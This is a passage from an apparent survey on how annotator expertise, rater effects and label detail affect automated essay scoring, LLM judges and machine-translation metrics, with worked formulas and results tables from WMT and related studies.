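In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing assessment to examine how rater effects in the training marks influence an engine's scores. They conclude that the engine "may replicate" effects such as severity and centrality. Their caution seems right, because much depends on how essays are allocated. They also note that developers rarely examine the quality of the marks they train on.

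One possible response is to remove suspect marks. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) tested this in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, using 1,840 essays that high-school students wrote for a Brazilian national exam. One annotator marked each essay and justified the mark in a comment. A linguist compiled five lists of expressions that suggest subjectivity, such as intensifiers and words of regret, and the researchers measured how close each comment came to each list. They then grouped the essays by the gap between the engine's score and the human mark, and removed the essays whose comments were least typical of their group from the training data.

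They tested the retrained engines on ordinary marks from the same collection and on 50 separate essays. Three linguists with doctorates had marked those 50 with unlimited time and instructions to be impartial, and the three gave each essay similar marks. The table shows the results for a small neural network, the best of five engines. The scores measure agreement with the human marks, and 1 is perfect agreement.

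| Share of training essays removed | Tested on ordinary marks | Tested on the linguists' marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 20% | 0.393 | 0.562 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 40% | 0.384 | 0.569 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

A developer with only the ordinary marks would have concluded that the clean-up made the engine worse. Amorim and colleagues attribute the drop to biases that remain in the ordinary test marks, so an engine scores lower when it no longer reproduces them. The other four engines show the same pattern.

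The test used only fifty essays, and essays on which three experts agree may be easier to mark than most. An unusual comment also doesn't prove that the mark beside it is biased. Still, discarding 30% of the training data would normally make an engine slightly worse, so the improvement on the linguists' marks is fairly good evidence that the method removed harmful data.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

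The scores in that table are quadratic weighted kappas (QWK), the standard measure in essay scoring. Like Cohen's kappa, QWK corrects for chance, but it also counts the size of each disagreement. A gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, and a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two marks}}{\text{average squared gap if the marks were paired at random}}$$

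Suppose the engine's marks and the human marks have the same average and each have a variance of 1. Pairing them at random gives an average squared gap of 2. If the actual average squared gap is 0.5, QWK is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

If the engine gives every essay exactly one point less than the annotator does, the correlation is a perfect 1, because the marks rise and fall together. But the squared gap is always 1, and it would average 2 + 1 = 3 if the marks were paired at random, so QWK is only 0.67. QWK therefore penalises an engine that is more severe than the annotators, although you can't tell from QWK alone whether severity or poor judgement lowered it. It doesn't penalise severity shared by the engine and all the annotators.

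### How high a perfect engine could score

Because human marks contain errors, even a perfect engine can't reach a QWK of 1. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out how high it could get, which extends the idea of a measurement ceiling from correct/incorrect labels to marks on a scale. The starting point is an old model from test theory:

$$\text{mark} = \text{true score} + \text{error}$$

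An essay's "true score" here is the average mark that the whole population of annotators would give it. The model assumes that errors average zero, are unrelated to the true score, and are independent between annotators. Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences in true scores.

If a single mark has a reliability of 0.5, half of its variance is error, so we can give the true scores and the errors a variance of 1 each. Most essay datasets use the average of two annotators' marks as the target. Averaging halves the error variance to 0.5, so the averaged mark has a total variance of 1.5 and a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.667.

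A perfect engine outputs the true score. Its covariance with the averaged mark is just the variance of the true scores, because the errors are unrelated to them. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$r_{\text{perfect}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{R_2} = \sqrt{0.667} \approx 0.816$$

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of the true scores, σ_Y is the standard deviation of the averaged marks, and R₂ is the reliability of the averaged marks.

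Uto also derives a more modest target, for an engine that makes errors as large as one annotator's but independent of theirs. The covariance is the same as before, but the engine's own scores now have a variance of 2:

$$r_{\text{human-like}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.5}} = \sqrt{R_1 R_2} = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.667} \approx 0.577$$

R₁ is the reliability of a single mark. Two annotators' individual marks would correlate at only 0.5, so their agreement is not an upper limit, although many essay-scoring papers have treated it as one.

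These figures are correlations. QWK is about the same as the correlation if the engine's marks have the same average and spread as the human marks, and lower if they don't. Uto checked the approximation by running 100 simulations of 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10. When the annotators' errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, a perfect engine had a QWK of 0.890, compared with the formula's estimate of 0.901. The simulated annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.683.

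### Where real engines stand

Uto applied the formulas to two public datasets. ASAP has English essays on eight topics, with two marks for each essay. ELLIPSE has essays by people learning English, and two annotators from a pool of 26 marked each essay on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Uto trained an engine based on BERT, a language model already several years old, and added published results for two stronger engines, NPCR and MTAA. The figures are average QWKs.

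| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect engine (estimate) | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Engine as noisy as one annotator (estimate) | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Two annotators with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| NPCR | 0.817 | – |
| MTAA | – | 0.685 |

The ELLIPSE estimates almost exactly match the worked example, so about half of the variance in a single ELLIPSE mark is error. An engine can apparently learn a lot from marks that noisy. MTAA's scores have an average correlation of 0.717 with the averaged marks. If all the errors are independent, dividing by 0.816 gives a correlation of about 0.88 with the true scores, compared with 0.71 for a single annotator.

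The averages don't show the large differences between topics. BERT scored below the annotators' agreement with each other on the second ASAP topic (0.698 against 0.814) but above it on the eighth (0.723 against 0.629).

The NPCR and MTAA results are not strictly comparable with the rest of the table. Uto's formulas need an average or a sum of the annotators' marks, but NPCR appears to use ASAP's official combined marks, which are a plain sum only for the first and seventh topics. Five of the other topics use the higher or the lower of the two annotators' marks, and the eighth has a special rule. On the first and seventh topics, NPCR scored 0.856 and 0.838, well above the human-like estimates of 0.777 and 0.778. MTAA was tested on different essays because its developers merged ELLIPSE's training and test essays and split them again.

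The derivation also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a fifth of the apparent true-score variance is really an error the annotators share, such as a tendency to overrate long essays, and this error is unrelated to the mark an essay deserves. The annotators agree with each other as much as before, so the estimated ceiling is still 0.816. But an engine that gave every essay the mark it deserved would reach only √(0.8/1.5) = 0.73, while one that overrated long essays just as the annotators do could reach 0.816. Uto acknowledges that shared biases can make the real ceiling lower than the estimate. The simulation used independent errors, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

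### Testing against more annotators

Researchers can reduce the independent error in test marks by collecting more marks per essay. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, did this for a French exam that places candidates on six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-complete mastery. They trained engines on a main set of 27,683 essays, nearly all marked by two annotators, and tested them on both that set and another 961 essays, each marked by 9 to 55 annotators.

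| | Main set: QWK | Main set: exact level | Many annotators: QWK | Many annotators: exact level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best engine | 0.89 | 60% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Single annotators | 0.91 | 75% | 0.88–0.89 | 59–65% |

The engine did slightly better than single annotators when both were compared with the larger panels, where one person's mark counts for little. Single annotators looked clearly better than the engine on the main set, but that comparison favoured them because the reference level for each essay depended heavily on the marks of the same two people.

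On the main set, the engine recognised only about 40% of C2 essays and placed most of the others at C1. It did much better at C2 on the second set, which larger panels had marked. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that annotators struggle to mark C2 consistently, partly because its official descriptions are vague. Some of the engine's apparent errors were therefore probably errors in the test marks.

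Other errors came from the engine itself, which relied heavily on spelling. It gave the lowest level to some badly spelled essays that annotators had placed two levels higher, at B1, for their fluency and sentence structure. A larger panel of annotators can expose this kind of mistake because the annotators don't make it.

### Allowing for error in human marks

More marks for every essay may cost too much, but a statistical correction can sometimes stand in for them. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares the engine with the true scores instead of the noisy marks:

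$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between engine score and true score}}{\text{variance of true scores}}$$

An engine's PRMSE is 1 if it always gives the true score, 0 if it does only as well as giving every essay the average mark, and negative if it does worse.

Nobody can observe true scores directly, but researchers can estimate how closely an engine matches them. If the errors are independent, the engine's average squared gap from the human marks equals its average squared gap from the true scores plus the error variance of the marks. Researchers can estimate that error variance from the disagreement between annotators and subtract it. In the worked example, the average of two marks has an error variance of 0.5. If the engine's average squared gap from those marks is 0.8, its average squared gap from the true scores is 0.3 and its PRMSE is 0.7.

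Tian and colleagues point out that this requires more than one human mark, which rules out many datasets. The subtraction also depends on the same assumption as Uto's ceilings, so an engine that copies an error the human markers share gets a higher PRMSE.

PRMSE corrects the evaluation of an engine but leaves its training marks as they were. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish instead correct the marks, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing organisations use to estimate ability from test answers. Their version, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates the quality of each text and the habits of each annotator together:

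$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator gives mark *k* instead of the mark just below it. These odds rise with text quality, θ, and fall with criterion difficulty, δ, annotator severity, ρ, and the threshold between the two marks, τ. Each annotator has their own thresholds, whose spacing shows whether they avoid the ends of the scale.

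For example, if an annotator of average severity (ρ = 0) has odds of 2.7 to 1 of giving a text a 4 instead of a 3, an annotator with a severity of 1 has even odds for the same text. The model therefore estimates that a text is better if its 3 came from the severe annotator than if it came from the average one.

The annotators must have some texts in common for this to work. If one group marks only texts that nobody else marks, the model can't separate that group's severity from the quality of its texts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five annotators per text, with some texts shared between groups.

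They tried the model on 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 had the highest raw average of the models, between the averages for the human-written summaries and for a simple baseline, the first three sentences of each article. After the correction, two models trained with RLHF scored higher than all the other models and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its ratings from severe annotators, including one who kept to the middle of the scale.

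The new ranking is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source separately because the data could not support a single model for all 19, so the resulting scores may not share one scale. They call the work a proof of concept and did not train a judge on the corrected ratings. Uto cites a 2021 essay-scoring method that learns from corrected scores of this kind.

The correction also can't remove an error that all the annotators share, because the model measures each annotator's severity relative to the others. So it should help most where a project has few annotators or has divided the texts unevenly among them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that AI labelling projects often have smaller and less well-trained pools of annotators than the large testing companies, where some research has found large rater effects to be uncommon.

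### Language models as essay markers

Prompted LLM judges now do some essay scoring too. They also have rater effects, but these come from the model and the prompt, so better annotators would not remove them.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models, including versions of Claude and Llama, score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model's marks averaged 30 points above the human ones, and the most severe model's averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point difference. On four ASAP topics, the most severe and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human annotators differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates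 the contrast, but after Sunkavalli allowed for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the annotators'.

However, *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper that also used a many-facet Rasch model, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

Scoring an essay several times and averaging the results made Sunkavalli's judges more consistent but left their severity unchanged. Using 100 human-marked essays to estimate and subtract each judge's average offset worked better, and reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the share of all essays that one severe judge failed but the human markers passed fell from 56% to 10%. After the correction, the judge passed another 16% of all essays that the human markers failed, so it still disagreed with them on about a quarter of the pass/fail decisions. The human marks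 were themselves only a single set, taken from websites that correct practice essays.

The correction also has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, which a school could have mistaken for a decline in its students' writing.

Sunkavalli leaves open how halo in the models compares with halo in trained people. The planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When models and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human annotators. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the six cheaper models, which suggests that a detailed set of marks can be more informative when each criterion is marked separately.

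The choice of scale can also affect how closely a prompted judge agrees with humans. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on three scales. The items came from general benchmarks and included no student essays. The study compared the average human and average model scores using an intraclass correlation, which, like QWK, falls if one side consistently marks more harshly. Agreement was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100. The best scale varied between benchmarks, and 0 to 10 did best on one of them.

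This experiment provides little evidence about whether finer labels are better, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. Someone using the 0 to 5 scale could enter 3.7, so the shorter scale was not necessarily coarser. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that scales with more points made the scores of seven prompted judges more reliable on average, and recommends trying five or seven points when a judge's reliability is low.

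## Translation: crowd ratings and professional error marking

Unlike essay markers, translation annotators have an original text to check against. Someone who reads both languages well can often show that a particular word is wrong, so translation is a good place to look for the effects of expertise and more detailed labels.

Annotator expertise and label detail became an issue in machine translation in 2018, when Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that ratings of its output did not differ significantly from those of professional translations. The ratings came from bilingual crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time.

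Two groups soon repeated the test with professional translators. Läubli and colleagues found that professionals favoured the human translations when they read whole documents, but their preference was much less clear when they read isolated sentences. Readers of isolated sentences can miss errors such as one company being given two different names, because each sentence may be plausible on its own. Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher, and professional translators saw a wider gap than non-experts did.

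*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sums up the dispute by saying that professionals could tell human from machine translation but crowd workers could not. However, the re-tests also changed the context and the source texts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from expertise.

### From one score to a list of errors

Most of the labels in this field come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. Its campaigns and related studies use four main labeling methods.

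| Method | What the annotator enters | Usual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | One score from 0 to 100 | Crowd workers, researchers |
| Scalar Quality Metric (SQM) | One score from 0 to 6 | Crowd workers or professionals |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | The place, category and severity of each error | Professional translators |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | The place and severity of each error, then a score from 0 to 100 | Experts |

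In MQM the annotator never gives an overall score. A formula adds up the errors, so a higher score means a worse translation. An error is major if it could mislead the reader and minor if a reader would notice it without losing the meaning. Annotators can also log a matter of taste as neutral, which costs nothing. Freitag and colleagues used these weights:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (text too garbled to pick out separate errors) | 25 |
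| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

A system might translate the German sentence "Die Brücke bleibt am Montag gesperrt, weil die Arbeiten länger dauern" (the bridge will stay closed on Monday because the work is taking longer) as "The bridge remains open on Monday, because the works take longer." "Open" is a major mistranslation and adds 5 points to the score. "Works" is a minor error and adds 1. The comma, which German requires and English does not, adds 0.1. The total is 6.1, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible score, since annotators mark at most five errors in each segment (usually a sentence).

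If three annotators mark the sentence and one overlooks "open", their scores are 6.1, 6.1 and 1.1, and the average is 4.4. Someone who doesn't read German, or reads it in a hurry, could easily give the sentence a high mark on a single scale because it is almost fluent.

The weights are partly a convention. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with clear differences between systems.

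### Separating expertise from detail

Freitag and colleagues then used all this to re-rate translations from WMT's 2020 competition. They took 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, with ten versions of each. Three of the German versions and two of the English ones were human translations, and the rest came from leading machine systems. The same translations got three new sets of labels:

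- Crowd workers rated them from 0 to 6, with one rating per segment.
- Six professional translators per language pair rated them on the same scale, with three ratings per segment.
- Six other professionals per language pair marked errors with MQM, again three to a segment.

The first two sets differ mainly in who gave the labels, and the last two mainly in how detailed the labels were. The table shows how the human translations and some of the machine systems ranked, both here and in WMT's original campaign.

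| | Original campaign | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Chinese–English** | | | | |
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

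Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system, whichever method they used, but crowd workers using the same 0–6 scale did not. The crowd workers' average scores for the ten German versions also varied much less, from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals.

Linguists produced the Human P translation by rewording an existing one as much as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. Professionals rated it 0.37 points above the best machine system, while crowd workers rated it 0.07 points below. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. If so, crowd workers share a bias that more crowd ratings would not remove. Random error is already small, because even if single ratings strayed randomly by a full point, their average over 1,418 segments would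 typically be off by only about 0.03.

More detailed labels changed the ranking of systems very little. On English–German, the two professional methods differed only in the order of two neighbouring machine systems, and on Chinese–English they differed only in a tie. Ranking systems by major errors alone also gave almost the same order as the full MQM score.

On individual segments, the two professional methods agreed much less, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. This correlation is the share of translation pairs that two sets of labels rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.5 means that three in four pairs are ranked in the same order.

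Freitag and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer MQM when translations are close in quality. They note that two Chinese–English systems, DiDi and Tencent, scored only 0.04 apart on the professionals' 0–6 scale but further apart under MQM. That comparison is weak because MQM scores cover a wider range. The gap was about 9% of the distance between the best and worst of the ten versions on the 0–6 scale and about 12% under MQM.

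The correlation of 0.5 does not show which method is more accurate either. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites earlier work in which individual MQM annotators had Kendall correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 with one another, so independent errors in both sets of labels could explain much of the disagreement.

Error marking has a clear advantage for anyone who wants to know what to fix. In English–German, machine systems received 4.3 times as many penalty points for mistranslation as human translators did. Human translators did worse than the machines on additions, perhaps because they added words to make the text flow. Two machine systems, Tohoku and eTranslation, had similar totals but different weaknesses. Tohoku was outstanding in accuracy and average in fluency, while eTranslation was the reverse.

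### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The crowd and the professionals differed in more than expertise. Each segment had one crowd rating but three professional ones, and the professionals had experience rating translations and presumably took more care. The study therefore measures the overall effect of hiring professionals rather than the effect of expertise alone.

Unlike the new ratings, the original campaign covered only some documents for each system, and the selection varied between systems. Its Chinese–English workers compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of with the Chinese, which may have penalised good translations that used other words. Human B came ninth of only nine versions there, because the ranking left out Human A. A mix of researchers and translators, rather than a crowd, rated the German translations and placed Human P tenth. Raters with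 a professional background can still produce a different ranking from the professionals' if the ratings are sparse, and after quality control the campaign had fewer than one German rating for every two segments.

Professional annotators also differed from one another. The harshest of the six German annotators gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient, and one used the "awkward style" category for problems that others seem to have called inaccuracies. Everyone who marked a document marked all ten versions of it, so a harsh annotator raises every system's penalty score by a similar amount and hardly changes the systems' ranking.

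Freitag and colleagues did not ask crowd workers to use MQM. IndicMT Eval, a 2023 dataset of error-marked translations into five Indian languages, tried this, but the crowd workers could not apply MQM consistently, so language experts did the work instead. This fits the restaurant reviews discussed earlier, where the choice of annotator mattered far more once the task was to mark exact words. Finer labels seem to need better annotators, so a project that wants more detail may also need to hire experts.

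The combination is expensive, at an estimated $1 or so per segment for three annotators, according to the MQM guidelines. Freitag and colleagues found in simulations that getting close to their full ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English, where the systems were harder to tell apart. With a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents worked better than rating fewer documents in full.

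### How metrics beat the crowd

Automatic metrics also agreed better with the new labels than with the old ones. Freitag and colleagues re-tested the metrics from the 2020 competition, and almost all of them came closer to the MQM professionals' ranking of the machine systems than the campaign's own human raters had. The metrics' average Kendall correlation with the MQM ranking was 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. With the campaign's ranking, it was 0.44 and 0.31.

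Many of the metrics that followed professional judgement more closely than the campaign's raters did were not trained on ratings. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, and chrF does the same with character sequences. For English–German, chrF had a correlation of 0.8 with the MQM ranking. Professional translators wrote the references, so comparing a translation with them makes use of professional expertise without any labelling. A metric also scores every system by the same standard, while the raters saw different documents for different systems.

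COMET and BLEURT, two learned metrics in the competition, were trained on ratings from earlier WMT campaigns, many of them by crowd workers. A judge trained on thousands of such ratings can average out independent errors that remain in a single campaign's results. But metrics could do well on English–German without training on ratings. Five simple overlap metrics, including BLEU and chrF, averaged 0.68 on that pair, slightly above the average for all metrics, though they did worse than average on Chinese–English.

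The metrics' success was also limited to a handful of machine systems, and on average the correlations for Chinese–English could easily have arisen by chance. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the ranking, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English. The metrics could rank machine systems but failed to rank the better human translations above them, which was also the crowd's main mistake. Crowd labels can't be the only cause, since overlap metrics penalise any translation that departs from the reference.

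### Training on crowd scores and on professional marks

COMET's standard design first uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. A small network, trained by regression on human scores, then predicts a quality score from these numbers. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMET-22 was trained mainly on direct assessment (DA) scores collected between 2017 and 2019.

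Google's MetricX metrics use the same kind of loss but learn from both kinds of label. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model first on DA scores, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, and then on MQM scores, which are better but covered only four pairs at the time.

Before the first stage, the team adjusted each DA score for the habits of the person who gave it:

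$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{annotator's average}}{\text{annotator's standard deviation}}$$

Standardizing each annotator's scores turns a 70 into −1 if the annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. A 40 from a harsher annotator who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20 also becomes −1. This removes differences in severity, but it can go wrong if an annotator's average is low because they happened to get bad translations. The adjustment brought no benefit for MQM scores, which Juraska and colleagues attribute to the small group of annotators and their shared rules.

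The team also left out the 2021 DA scores for translations into English because they made the metric worse, and most of those from 2022 because the crowd platform's quality had been falling. More surprisingly, the metric improved when they left out the MQM labels from 2020, the year that Freitag and colleagues had re-rated, so professional labels are evidently not useful in every training set.

Juraska and colleagues tested several versions on DA scores from 2023 to see what the second stage did. Each table cell gives the segment-level correlation with the human scores, followed by the share of translation pairs that the metric ordered as the humans did.

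| Training labels | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Czech | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 0.60 / 61.8% | 0.42 / 56.3% | 0.43 / 59.5% | 0.53 / 61.1% |
| DA, then MQM | 0.48 / 61.6% | 0.35 / 56.0% | 0.40 / 57.4% | 0.44 / 61.7% |
| DA, then MQM with some DA | 0.54 / 61.9% | 0.36 / 56.7% | 0.43 / 60.2% | 0.53 / 62.3% |

Training on professional marks lowered the correlation with crowd scores for all four language pairs, much as training on cleaner essay marks had lowered agreement with ordinary ones. But for English–German and Chinese–English, the metric still ranked translations almost as before, and the correlation fell largely because MQM scores are distributed differently from crowd scores.

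English–Czech had no MQM training labels, and the metric got worse at ordering Czech translations too. Accuracy fell by two points for segments and by almost five, from 87.6% to 82.9%, for whole systems. The team suggests that the model partly forgot languages that were missing from the second stage. Mixing in one DA score for every four MQM scores recovered most of the lost accuracy and did little harm on professional test labels. However, German–English also had no MQM labels and its segment accuracy rose slightly, so the evidence for forgetting is mixed. Each version was also trained only once, and because these language pairs had only DA scores to test on, it is hard to tell whether the model forgot a language or moved away from the crowd's standard.

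The second stage also left the metric weak at detecting empty or cut-short translations. Competition entries rarely have these faults, so even expert annotators could give the metric few examples to learn from. Without extra examples, one version of MetricX-24 trained on MQM in its second stage scored an empty translation below a real one only 51% of the time. It detected missing text in 69% of cases, which rose to 82% when the team mixed DA scores back in, and to 96% when they added artificial examples of bad translations instead.

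### A direct test against professional labels

The next version allows a more direct comparison because *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) tested each training recipe on professional MQM labels and expert ESA labels from 2024. This version is based on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The first four columns of figures show accuracy in ordering translations of the same segment. The last two show how closely the metric matched the human results in its ranking of systems and its certainty about each difference.

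| Training labels | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Nine ESA pairs | Systems, three MQM pairs | Systems, nine ESA pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 50.4 | 68.5 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| MQM only | 54.7 | 68.8 | 56.4 | 54.2 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| DA, then both | 55.7 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 55.1 | 85.8 | 87.1 |

Training on MQM labels made the metric better at scoring individual segments on all three MQM language pairs. The gain was 4.3 points for English–German but only 0.3 and 1.9 for the other two. Of the three, only English–German had MQM labels in the training data, so part of its gain may come from learning how professionals mark German in particular.

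For ranking whole systems, cheap DA labels did as well as professional ones or better. One would expect this if many of the DA annotators' errors are independent, since such errors cancel out in training and when the metric averages its scores for a system. The wider range of languages in the DA data probably helped too. Again, each result comes from a single run. The best recipe for segments used both kinds of label. Its inputs included a tag for the kind of score to predict, so one metric could learn the two standards separately.

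In the same work, Juraska and colleagues trained a second model, GemSpanEval, to mark the words that professionals had marked as errors, the most detailed kind of label. For Japanese–Chinese, its F1 was about 25 out of 100, slightly below the 28 that Gemma 3 reached without this training. Even when the team added the Japanese–Chinese test labels to the training data, F1 rose only to 37. They say that the marks depend heavily on the annotators' behaviour, which varies between years and languages. Marking exactly which words are wrong gives more information than a score, but it also reflects more of the annotator's personal habits.

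### Learning from pairs

Tan and Monz kept the human ratings and changed how the metric learns from them. Their metric, ReMedy, is a reward model. They pair two translations of the same sentence and train the model to give the higher score to the one with the better human rating, using the Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin:

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^- - m)}}$$

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the model's scores for the better and worse translation, and *m* is the difference between their human ratings. If *m* is 0.5, a lead of 2 points counts as 1.5, and the loss is 0.20 instead of 0.13. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the human ratings differ more.

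Comparing translations in pairs can remove some rating errors. If a harsh annotator takes ten points off both translations, the difference between their scores is unchanged. This works only when the same person rated both, and it would not remove a preference for literal translations that annotators share.

On professional labels from 2022, ReMedy ordered 85.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 82.8% for a COMET-22 model built on the same language model. For segments, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. Tan and Monz credit the pairwise training, but the two metrics may have learned from different ratings. COMET's came mostly from 2017 to 2019, while ReMedy's sources also included later ones. On the chat datasets described earlier, by contrast, regression on scores did slightly better than learning from preferences.

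The margin itself had little effect. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter version, it raised segment accuracy from 54.9% to 55.2% and lowered system accuracy from 90.9% to 89.8%. The plain loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores themselves can grow without limit. Adding a penalty to prevent this helped far more, raising the average of the two accuracies from 65.9% to 72.9%.

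A 9-billion-parameter version of ReMedy scored 60.2% on 2024 segments, compared with 58.5% for MetricX-24, and matched the best learned metrics at ranking translation systems.

### New languages and stronger systems

WMT's 2025 competition was much harder for learned metrics. It had 16 language pairs, many of them new, and longer passages that the organisers had chosen for their difficulty. The table gives average agreement with human labels on the 14 pairs with reference translations. The last column leaves out translation systems that developers had probably tuned to score well on automatic metrics.

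| Judge | How it works | Segments | Systems | Systems, without tuned ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity in meaning to the reference | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | Shared characters with the reference | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on DA and MQM | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on DA | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

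chrF, which counts shared characters, beat metrics trained on years of human labels, including professional ones. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and do not fully explain it, but their analysis accounts for much of the gap. Developers often train translation systems to score well on a learned metric, so the translations can shift towards whatever the metric overrates, even though the labels it learned from are unchanged. Excluding these tuned systems shrank COMET-22's deficit against chrF from 0.080 to 0.016, and MetricX-25's from 0.078 to 0.030.

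Judges also had trouble with unfamiliar errors, such as output in the wrong script or language. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task asked for Cyrillic, or answered a request for Bhojpuri, an Indian language, with a mixture of languages. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each judge identified the translations that human annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. On Serbian, a second human annotator had an F1 of 86%, the prompted judge Claude 4 had 73%, MetricX-25 had 49% and COMET-22 had 42%. Tan and Monz had already found that COMET-22 and an earlier MetricX tended to prefer a translation in the wrong language to a correct one, while BLEU and chrF usually did not. A translation in the wrong language can still have the right meaning, and older training labels probably contained few examples of this error.

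The 2025 results also advanced the debate about human parity. The human reference came first alone in only five of the 14 language pairs. It ranked in the middle for English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, where annotators marked errors in each translation. Lavie and colleagues consider those three references poor. That is a reasonable reading, but it means that several machine systems now beat translations that a competition commissions from professionals.

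Metrics that depend heavily on references become less accurate when the references are poor. chrF's system-level agreement with humans was 0.15 lower on the language pairs with the worst references than on those with the best, while agreement was higher for several prompted judges that were given no references.

By 2026 the best prompted judges led on individual segments as well. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces results from that year's WMT competition for eight language pairs. The segment figures use a different measure from those of 2025, so they should be compared only within the table.

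| Judge | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (prompted) | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET (trained to mark MQM errors) | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 0.510 | 0.884 |

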